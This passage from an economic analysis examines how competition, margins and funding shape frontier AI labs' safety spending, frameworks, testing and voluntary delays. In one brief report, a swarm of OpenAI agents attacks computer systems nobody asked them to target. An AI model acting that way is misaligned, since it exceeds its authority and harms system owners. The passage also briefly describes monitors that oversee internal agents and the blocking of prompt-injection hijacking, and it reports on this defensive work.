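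The calculations also suggest that labs can offset some of the benefit of safety spending by moving faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, because the extra safety makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

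One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory implies that rivals should slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment to caution. Rivals also slow down in Gan's calculation, but not by much. If one lab adopts the 0.06% research share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve.

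### If every lab published its findings

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published all its findings about capabilities immediately. The labs would then share a single frontier and nobody could get ahead, so both the contest and the hazard externality would disappear. With three labs, each lab's research would have a third of its usual effect on both the common finishing date and the common hazard. Each lab would therefore weigh the full hazard against the benefit of finishing sooner, as someone setting a common rule would, and would slow to the pace that rule would require.

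This argument applies to complete and immediate publication, which goes much further than releasing a model's weights. Gan notes that publication delays and private research would bring back part of the contest, and that foreign rivals could also use published findings.

Existing open-weight models have a weaker effect. If cheap models always caught up within four months, no lab could lead by much more than that. In Gan's formula, a four-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 40%, while a year's lead raises it to 55%. But the first month of lead would still improve a lab's chances as much as before, so tied labs would still have a reason to speed up. Cheap models would reduce this motive more if they made customers less loyal to whoever finishes first. In Gan's calculation, halving the effect of a head start on a lab's odds lowers the chance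 of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

Full publication would also make it hard to pay for research. The labs in Gan's model don't have to cover their development costs, but a real lab that gave away every discovery would lose most of the lead that customers pay for. It might slow down because it ran out of money, and its safety team could lose funding too.

### A future prize far larger than today's profits

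The main objection to focusing on margins is that labs and their investors are pursuing something much bigger than the current market. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a commentator's essay, points out that the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, describes a potential market of $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. Since the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on information technology and software, the essay concludes that SpaceX must expect AI to replace a great deal of white-collar work.

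Investors have valued labs accordingly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists OpenAI's valuation at about 75 times its latest annual revenue, Anthropic's at 30 times and xAI's at 800 times. Those figures are now old. Anthropic's revenue has since grown enormously, but its share sale in November 2026 still valued it at about 19 times its annualized revenue.

By a rough calculation, a prize of this size could far exceed current profits in importance. In Gan's formula, a one-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize were worth $10 trillion, that month would be worth about $170 billion, ten times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even with a $1 trillion prize, the month would be worth $17 billion, as much as that quarter's revenue. A lab that believed these numbers would be unlikely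 to slow down just because cheaper models had cut its margin by a few percentage points.

The prize may be much smaller than labs hope. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* argues that the first lab to reach AGI won't capture the expected windfall at all. Cheaper models give this view some support, because if rivals can copy today's best model within months, they may be able to copy AGI too. But RAND describes how a lead could become permanent if more capable AI attracted more use and the revenue paid for further improvements. A four-month lead might then matter far more than it does now. Either way, labs' behaviour depends on what they and their investors believe about the prize, and they can believe in it for a long time before anyone finds out whether they are right.

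But somebody has to pay for the race in the meantime. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue more than covered its computing bill. A lab without that revenue would need investors to pay, and they would probably invest less if cheap models were taking its customers. RAND's account of a lasting lead also depends on revenue from current use. If that revenue went to the companies that host open-weight models, the leading lab would have less to reinvest.

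This limit would take a while to have an effect. At the end of September, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to cover all its operating costs for nearly two years at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. Google can also pay for AI development from its other businesses, so falling model prices would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI sooner than Google. Thin margins might then reduce the number of labs in the race, while those that remained still thought it was worth winning.

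Lower profits are therefore more likely to slow a lab by limiting what it can spend than by weakening its desire to be first. A lab that is short of money but still wants the prize for being first would try to protect the research that might win it. Safety work that neither attracts customers nor helps build the next model would be easier to cut.

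## How safety work is paid for, and which of it customers will buy

The most specific public figure for a frontier lab's safety spending is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of the compute it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and EconoTimes reported it in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

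### What labs disclose

The 6% figure is rough because it relies on best-effort labels of what each job was for (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). To check it, an outsider would need Anthropic's category definitions and would have to re-sort a random sample of the jobs (박 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*). Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to do this.

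Measuring safety work by its share of compute also leaves much of it out. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so Anthropic warns that the share doesn't measure its total effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception uses very few chips. A count of safety staff would include that researcher but leave out the chips.

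Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If between half and three quarters of that went to research, and the July week was typical, safety research used $300 million to $450 million of computing in the quarter. That is about 2% to 3% of revenue, or very roughly $1.5 billion a year. This estimate excludes salaries and the filters that run on customers' requests.

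The prospectus doesn't supply the missing information. Anthropic plans its compute as one pool, "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", in a passage that Gan quotes. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the danger from AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That may reflect what the company thinks investors want to hear more than what it will do.

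Labs could keep better records. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each lab log every job's chip hours and purpose, and publish the totals by category. They argue that good auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share, which is probably 3% to 4.5% of its total.

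In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning AI far more capable than people, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the promised amount.

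The pledge would have become less significant even if OpenAI had kept it, because it was a share of a fixed stock of compute. If a lab doubles its compute every year, 20% of today's stock is 1.25% of what the lab will have in four years. Gan also mentions a 2024 article in which Bengio and other prominent researchers asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Under that proposal, safety spending would rise as research budgets grew.

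### How much spending could be justified

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values reducing AI risk the way governments value road safety. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

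In Jones's model, a society can spend part of its income to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. It should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption, which gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk that remains. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life relative to their consumption.

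Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%. In about a third of the simulations, the optimal amount is zero, mainly because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

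These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in Jones's results it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year blocks, which overvalues lives tenfold. After correcting for this, the main example would justify no spending at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk, and the full 15.8% at a 10% risk.

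Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Very large safety budgets could still make sense to someone who thinks the risk is that high, but labs couldn't pay for them out of sales. Even 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly three times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026.

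A simpler calculation is more useful for judging one lab's budget. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Another $1.5 billion of safety work, about what Anthropic's safety computing seems to cost in a year, would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 2.3 million. Nobody knows whether it would, but the required reduction is very small.

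If a lab worth $1.5 trillion counts only the loss of its own business, a one-in-2.3-million reduction in risk is worth about $660,000 to it. It would need a much larger reduction, of one in a thousand, to justify the same $1.5 billion.

### Customers, investors and parent companies

Anthropic's customers now pay for most of what it does, including its safety research. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it.

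A lab that depends on customers loses revenue as soon as prices fall. If Anthropic's prices had been 5% lower in the third quarter and customers had used the same amount, its revenue would have been $850 million lower, a loss about two to three times the estimated cost of its safety computing. Cutting safety research therefore wouldn't make up for the revenue lost in a serious price war. It might still look attractive to a manager who has to find savings quickly, since long contracts make much of the computing bill hard to reduce.

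OpenAI has relied much more on investors, who pay for expected future earnings. They may keep paying through several years of thin margins if they expect large profits eventually, but they would then probably want the lab to spend the money on securing those profits. If they lose that confidence, funding can disappear much faster than sales would. A lab that had raised several years' costs in advance would have time to adjust, unlike one that needed new money every few months.

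Investors in Anthropic can't easily order it to cut safety work. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters through their company, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and doubts that it will act as a safety body. The protection for safety work therefore depends largely on what the founders want. Investors can also still decline to buy more shares when the company next needs money.

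Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for frontier AI with money from their other businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet. A fall in model prices would leave those businesses mostly intact, so each company could fund a safety team through years of losses on models. Its other businesses might also benefit from cheaper AI.

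An AI lab's parent company has other uses for its money. If frontier models stop looking profitable, it can shrink the whole AI division, including the safety team, without threatening its own survival. A parent that wants AI mainly to improve its existing products also has less reason to fund research on distant risks. But a disaster could lead to lawsuits and new rules that damage the entire group, so a rich parent has more to lose than an independent lab, unless limited liability confines the damage to the subsidiary.

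### Taking compute from customers or from research

Chips, like money, are scarce. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't serve a customer or help train a stronger model. Gan asks which of those two uses a lab should cut back if it has to do more safety research.

The scenario is again the 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and delaying no capability by more than 12 months.

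If the compute for safety work comes from the customers' share, new models arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but better models arrive later. That delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to models that are already somewhat dangerous.

Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns some things by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so almost tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only 36%. The increase still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58% in this scenario. If all the extra compute comes from customers, they lose the equivalent of about two months of average service.

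Starting from that position, Gan compares ways to obtain slightly more safety compute. The table shows the effects of one additional percentage point. Cumulative hazard is the total hazard over the takeoff period, and services are in the units of Gan's index.

| Who gives up the compute | Fall in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Fall in hazard per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
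| Capability research, if customers can use its chips afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more. Whether that justifies the delay depends on whether customers can use the research chips as soon as the takeoff period ends. If they can, delay deprives them of a great deal of extra service. They lose much less if the chips don't suit their work.

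Research is the cheaper source if finishing would raise the value of customers' service by less than 34%. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of compute, so research is cheaper if customers' share of compute would rise from 35.2% to less than about 63.5% after the finish. Customers would get 95% if they could use all the freed chips, and 45% if they could use none.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, cutting its share by one point causes less delay, and taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever customers could do with the chips. If research starts with less than 42%, taking compute from customers always does less harm. The amount of compute requested also matters. Once customers have lost about 30% of their services, each further cut hurts them so much that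 research should give up compute as well.

The result also depends on how quickly the benefit to customers of extra service diminishes. If the value of service grows with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, taking compute from research always means a smaller loss. Demirer and colleagues' short-run estimate of how customers respond to prices suggests that the benefit diminishes even faster, which also favours taking compute from research.

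In the main example, timing matters more than the choice of source. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51% instead of 58%, for the same loss of service. In the best plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the midpoint of capability development. Safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less at that stage because the models are still weaker.

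### Where the 73% comes from

Anthropic's financial statements imply that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Gan therefore concludes that at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to everything else, including research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users.

The 27% is consistent with the 85% gross margin that Palazzolo reported. Anthropic spent about $9.0 billion on computing in those six months, and 27% of that is $2.4 billion, so serving paying customers cost at most 15% of its $16.3 billion in revenue. The two figures may well rest on the same lines of the filing, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence.

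Gan then argues that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because 73% is above the 64% at which research becomes the cheaper source. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and safety work, while the 64% refers to capability research alone. If the 73% is exact, capability research exceeds 64% only if the other uses together take less than nine percentage points. They could take more, since Anthropic offers a free chatbot and uses Claude to write most of its own code. Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64%.

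Epoch AI estimates, in figures Gan cites, that research took up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. For OpenAI, it estimates about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025. Some labs are therefore above the line in some years, and others are below it. The evidence leans towards taking compute from research at Anthropic in 2026, mostly because the customer share is already so low, but it is too weak to support a general rule.

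Unlike Gan's regulator, a lab cares about profit. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on computing for paying customers brought in at least $6.70 of revenue. The company says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so it could probably have sold more by moving chips out of research. Gan infers that Anthropic values using a chip for research more than the sales it gives up. A safety team that asks for more chips is therefore competing with paying customers and other research, and the lab values both uses at several times what the chips cost.

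If cheaper rivals forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 40%, a dollar of computing for customers would bring in about $4.00. The lab would have less money, but it would also give up less revenue for each chip it moved from serving customers to safety research. The value it puts on capability research might not fall, because that depends on what it hopes to earn from future models. Thinner margins could therefore make it easier to move computing to safety research from customers, but not from capability research.

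### Safety work that buyers want

Some safety work pays for itself because customers want the result.

| Safety work | Who gains most | Buyers' reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions reliably | The buyer | Strong |
| Protecting a buyer's data, and stopping hidden text from hijacking a model | The buyer and its own customers | Strong |
| Blocking help with weapons or cyberattacks | Possible victims | Weak, and the blocks can get in the buyer's way |
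| Testing for dangerous abilities, and research on aligning future models | Everyone | Very weak |

A bank that uses an AI agent to move money will pay for one that doesn't send the money to the wrong account. But it gains almost nothing by buying a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, because that refusal makes everyone slightly safer, whichever lab they buy from.

Suppose a misuse filter adds $3 to the cost of serving a customer and is worth nothing to them. A frontier lab that charges $100 and spends $15 on serving would lose less than 4% of its gross profit. A company that hosts a similar open-weight model for $20, and also spends $15 on serving, would lose 60%. The frontier lab can easily afford the filter as long as customers pay a premium for its model. If competition pushed its price down to $20, it would have the same reason as the host to leave the filter out.

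Labs also have their own reasons to pay for some safety work. Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work on its internal systems. In August 2026 the monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. An agent that damaged a training run would hurt Anthropic directly, so the company would probably keep paying for these monitors even in a bad year.

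Safety research that also makes models more capable is attractive for the same reason. A method that teaches a model to follow complicated instructions may make it both safer and easier to sell. A lab that wanted to report a large safety budget could favour such projects, or reclassify projects it would have funded anyway as safety work. In Gan's results, a fixed rule for dividing compute came close to the best choice under ten different assumptions about safety research, but did much worse when safety work also sped up capabilities.

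### Whether a reputation for safety wins customers

Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its reputation for safety attracts enterprise customers. If that is right, competition could increase some safety spending, because labs would try to outdo one another in the kinds of safety that buyers notice.

Sales data are consistent with the claim but don't show that it is true. Anthropic's large share of spending on Vercel's gateway may reflect its strength in programming. The teams that replaced Anthropic's most expensive model with one of its cheaper ones may have done so because they trusted the company or because they found the switch easy.

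Large businesses have also moved quickly to open-weight models, according to the Databricks figures. Many of these buyers are presumably still careful about security, and they may prefer an open-weight model because they can run it on their own machines without sending confidential data to a lab. But the model that best protects a buyer's data can be less safe for the public, because people who download the weights can train away the refusals.

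These conflicts can arise within a single product. Keeping records of customers' requests makes misuse easier to detect, but many businesses don't want a supplier to hold their data. Mowshowitz lists data-retention problems with Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, alongside disappointing models and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra. There is no estimate of how much each reason mattered.

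Surveys alone can't show whether safety affects what customers buy, since a manager can tell an interviewer that safety is important without spending anything on it. Better evidence would come from customers who had to choose between two equally capable models at the same price, one from a lab with a clearly better safety record. The closest evidence is the premium for closed models that Demirer and colleagues found, but safety may explain only a small part of that premium.

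Buyers probably treat safety mostly as a minimum requirement. A hospital may reject a model that fails its security review, but it has little reason to pay extra for more safety once a model has passed. If so, commercial demand gives labs a reason to do the safety work that a review covers, but much less reason to study dangers that no customer has asked about or to hold back a model that customers want.

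### Research that pays off sooner or later

Labs also have to choose between safety research with quick results and research that may take many years. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, changed its priorities on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus less on fully explaining neural networks and more on safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

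The team found a complete explanation hard to reach, but made better progress translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Expecting AI to advance quickly would be reason enough for Anthropic to choose practical tools over longer research projects. If most of the danger will arrive within three years, a project that needs five will come too late. Practical tools also give researchers a chance to find out what works on current models before they have to rely on it. Financial pressure could lead a company to the same choice, but there is little reason to assume that motive here, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and had plenty of cash.

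If progress is slower than forecast, or if the quick methods stop working on more capable models, a fuller understanding of neural networks might have been the better investment. Customers are unlikely to pay for that kind of research, because they couldn't use the results for years and everyone else would get them too.

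## What labs have promised and done under competitive pressure

Safety work that customers won't pay for depends largely on what labs promise and whether they keep those promises when a rival is close behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards the lab intends to put in place first. All three labs have also reserved the option to depart from their frameworks if their rivals are less careful.

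### What the frameworks allow

| Lab and version | What the lab may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer reaches the same level of danger, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make some protections depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones | None stated |
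| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and stay more protective |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Go ahead on the argument that its models add relatively little to risks other systems already create | Explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust |

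OpenAI added its clause when it replaced its December 2023 framework. The conditions in the last row come from Sharma (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. Suppose three labs all block requests for help with weapons, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. The first lab to remove its filters raises the chance to 4%, the second raises it to 5% and the third to 5.5%. The second and third labs can each truthfully claim to have added little. If one of them later restores its filters alone, it takes on all the disadvantages of filtering but reduces the risk by at most half a percentage point. The clauses therefore make it easy for a lab to follow a careless rival and give it little reason to restore its filters afterward.

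The careless rival could be an open-weight developer. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so once such a model can do something dangerous, a frontier lab can argue that its own filters no longer protect anyone. Cheaper models could therefore weaken safeguards even without reducing the labs' profits. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a similar worry in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI will "rethink some of those guardrails" as open Chinese models compete with them.

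Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a promise of regular public risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought every lab should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic also argued that dangerous abilities had proved harder to measure than it expected and that governments had been slow to regulate.

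According to Time, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it is ahead, so rivals with cheaper or better models would release it from the obligation.

Competition is the best explanation for the February revision, and the difficulty of measuring risk is a plausible second one. Lack of money doesn't explain it, because investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that same month and its revenue was growing very quickly.

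Anthropic had also made a smaller change in May 2025, narrowing its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against some sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the requirement to fit the release, though it may also have concluded that no company could meet the original requirement.

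### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. According to the Washington Post, the company squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3, and linked the shorter tests to pressure to keep up with rivals. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, also described its time with o3 as relatively short.

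A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If testers find a constant share of the remaining abilities each week and need two months to find half, a one-week test finds about 8%. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. If automation made testing ten times faster, one week would find about 55%, slightly more than the original two months. The number of days alone therefore can't show how much less thorough the tests were. Most of the people who complained also did so anonymously.

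Competition explains these cases better than thin profits do. OpenAI was losing money, but it had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion a couple of weeks before it released o3, so it could have paid for more testing. It apparently didn't want to take the time.

Safety reports have also come out late, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety information for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it didn't consider the model a frontier one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report the following month.

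Google was one of the most profitable companies in the world at the time, so a lab with plenty of money can publish its reports late too. Competition explains late reports less well than it explains short tests, because writing up tests a lab has already run needn't delay a release by much. The labs may have given the reports a low priority, knowing that they would face few consequences for publishing late.

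### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organizations that build or defend widely used software, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Under this program, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of its public Opus model.

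The same decision could be good business, according to the theory in *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). Anthropic sells a coding tool, Claude Code, and also supplies the models behind rival tools. A lab in this position may gain by giving its rivals slower service or a weaker model, even if it charges them the same price.

Suppose a lab earns $100 from each customer of its own coding tool and $30 from each customer of a rival tool that runs on the lab's model. The lab then gives the rival a weaker model.

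| | Effect on the lab's profit |
|---|---|
| 10 customers switch to the lab's own tool | 10 × ($100 − $30) = +$700 |
| 20 customers leave for tools that run on another lab's model | 20 × $30 = −$600 |
| Total | +$100 |

If 30 customers left instead of 20, the lab would lose $200 overall. In Besanson's model, the lab has more reason to discriminate when its own applications are very profitable, and less reason when it charges more for access or when worse service drives more rivals away. Cheap models of nearly equal quality should therefore discourage this behaviour, because rivals could switch to them.

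A restricted top model is different because the companies left out can't buy an equivalent anywhere. Besanson describes this advantage in terms of the capability gap between the tiers and how exclusive the group of partners is, and argues that it lasts longer than the gains from slow service. But the advantage ends when another lab catches up. OpenAI, for example, now has its own strong security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

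The theory shows that Anthropic had a commercial reason to restrict Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that Anthropic acted for that reason. It also assumes a single supplier, and Besanson presents the estimates for individual companies as rough comparisons. A better test of Anthropic's motive is who got access. A lab that wanted to profit from scarcity would probably sell to the highest bidders and keep its competitors out. Anthropic chose organizations that could fix important software, offered them free use, and included Google and Microsoft, which both compete with it.

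This looks more like caution than profit-seeking, though Anthropic also benefits from its choice of partners. Amazon and Google are among its investors and suppliers, and $100 million of free use is good advertising to some of the world's largest software buyers.

A changed estimate of the risk is therefore the best explanation for the restriction, because Mythos Preview could do things that earlier models couldn't. A shortage of computing power probably made the decision easier, since a lab that can't serve everyone gives up less revenue by restricting access. Anthropic was already short of capacity in 2026, and the model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run.

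The restriction also didn't fully work. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorized group reached the model on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to an outside company's systems.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A system of government access and approval has developed since then, and an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as licensing in practice. Although the government caused the withdrawal, the episode is useful as a rare case of a frontier lab losing its best products for a few weeks while its rivals kept selling theirs.

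There seems to be no published figure for what this cost, but data from Vercel's gateway allow a rough estimate. It assumes that Fable 5, Anthropic's top model on general sale that summer, was one of the two. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway and Anthropic's models together for 65%, so Fable 5 brought in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue there. At the end of July, Anthropic's total revenue was running at about $178 million a day. If Fable 5's share was the same across all of Anthropic's sales, 19 days without it would cost at most about $0.7 billion.

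The loss was smaller if customers used Anthropic's other models in the meantime. We can estimate it by assuming that, without the withdrawal, June's spending would have followed the same pattern as July's. Anthropic's June share would then have been 65% if all the Fable 5 spending had stayed with the company, and about 57% if all of it had gone to rivals. The actual share was 61%, so about half may have stayed. That would put the loss at around $0.35 billion, or 3% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. This estimate is rough because many other things can move market share by a few points from one month to the next.

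Few customers seem to have left for good. Anthropic's share on the gateway was higher in July than in June and stayed about the same in August, and its total revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. A fast-growing lab can evidently survive a few weeks without its best models. A voluntary delay might lose more customers, because they may forgive an interruption by the government more easily than they forgive a lab for falling behind.

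Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over its self-imposed limits on military use of its models. It would not agree to let the military use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order for federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

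In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic kept a restriction that was costing it business, while private customers brought in enough money to make up for the loss. A lab that depended on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Slowing down alone

Labs have sometimes delayed models voluntarily. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying it was worried about starting a race. It released the model in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become widely known. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, and released it less than a month later. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they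 were public. The delay cost OpenAI little revenue, since it planned to give the model away.

During 2026 Anthropic said several times how far it would go on safety without its rivals. On 1 June it confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Three days later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it published a report arguing that the world should keep the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic said in the report that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, techtrenches.dev notes.

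In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs deliberately slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Limits on the pace of development would need coordination between companies, with government support.

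The October prospectus took the same position. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that pacing, apart from the evaluators, "needs to be across the industry or it's no good". By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which is the process Amodei wanted to slow down, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

Anthropic then went slightly further than it had promised. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei said that the company would wait longer if it wasn't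 satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees also moved from capability teams to safety projects.

A six-week delay is meaningful at the current pace. Amodei argues that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now brings about as much improvement as twelve weeks did then. If the release slipped by the full six weeks, the earlier calculation for waits of 60 and 90 days implies that the model would launch with about 29% less market share.

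The actual loss is probably smaller. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments until January, which is valuable while it is short of capacity. It may also make up some of the time in later stages of training. Still, a compute shortage doesn't explain why the company would move 100 people off capability work.

A changed estimate of the risk fits the timing best, since the delay followed the incidents and the acceleration that Amodei had described in September. The delay was easier because Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record share sale completed 11 days before the announcement. Another motive, openly stated, was to influence other labs and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, Amodei describes a strategy of using responsible practices to attract staff and customers, so that other companies feel they have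 to copy those practices. He still considers a full stop or pause neither feasible nor desirable.

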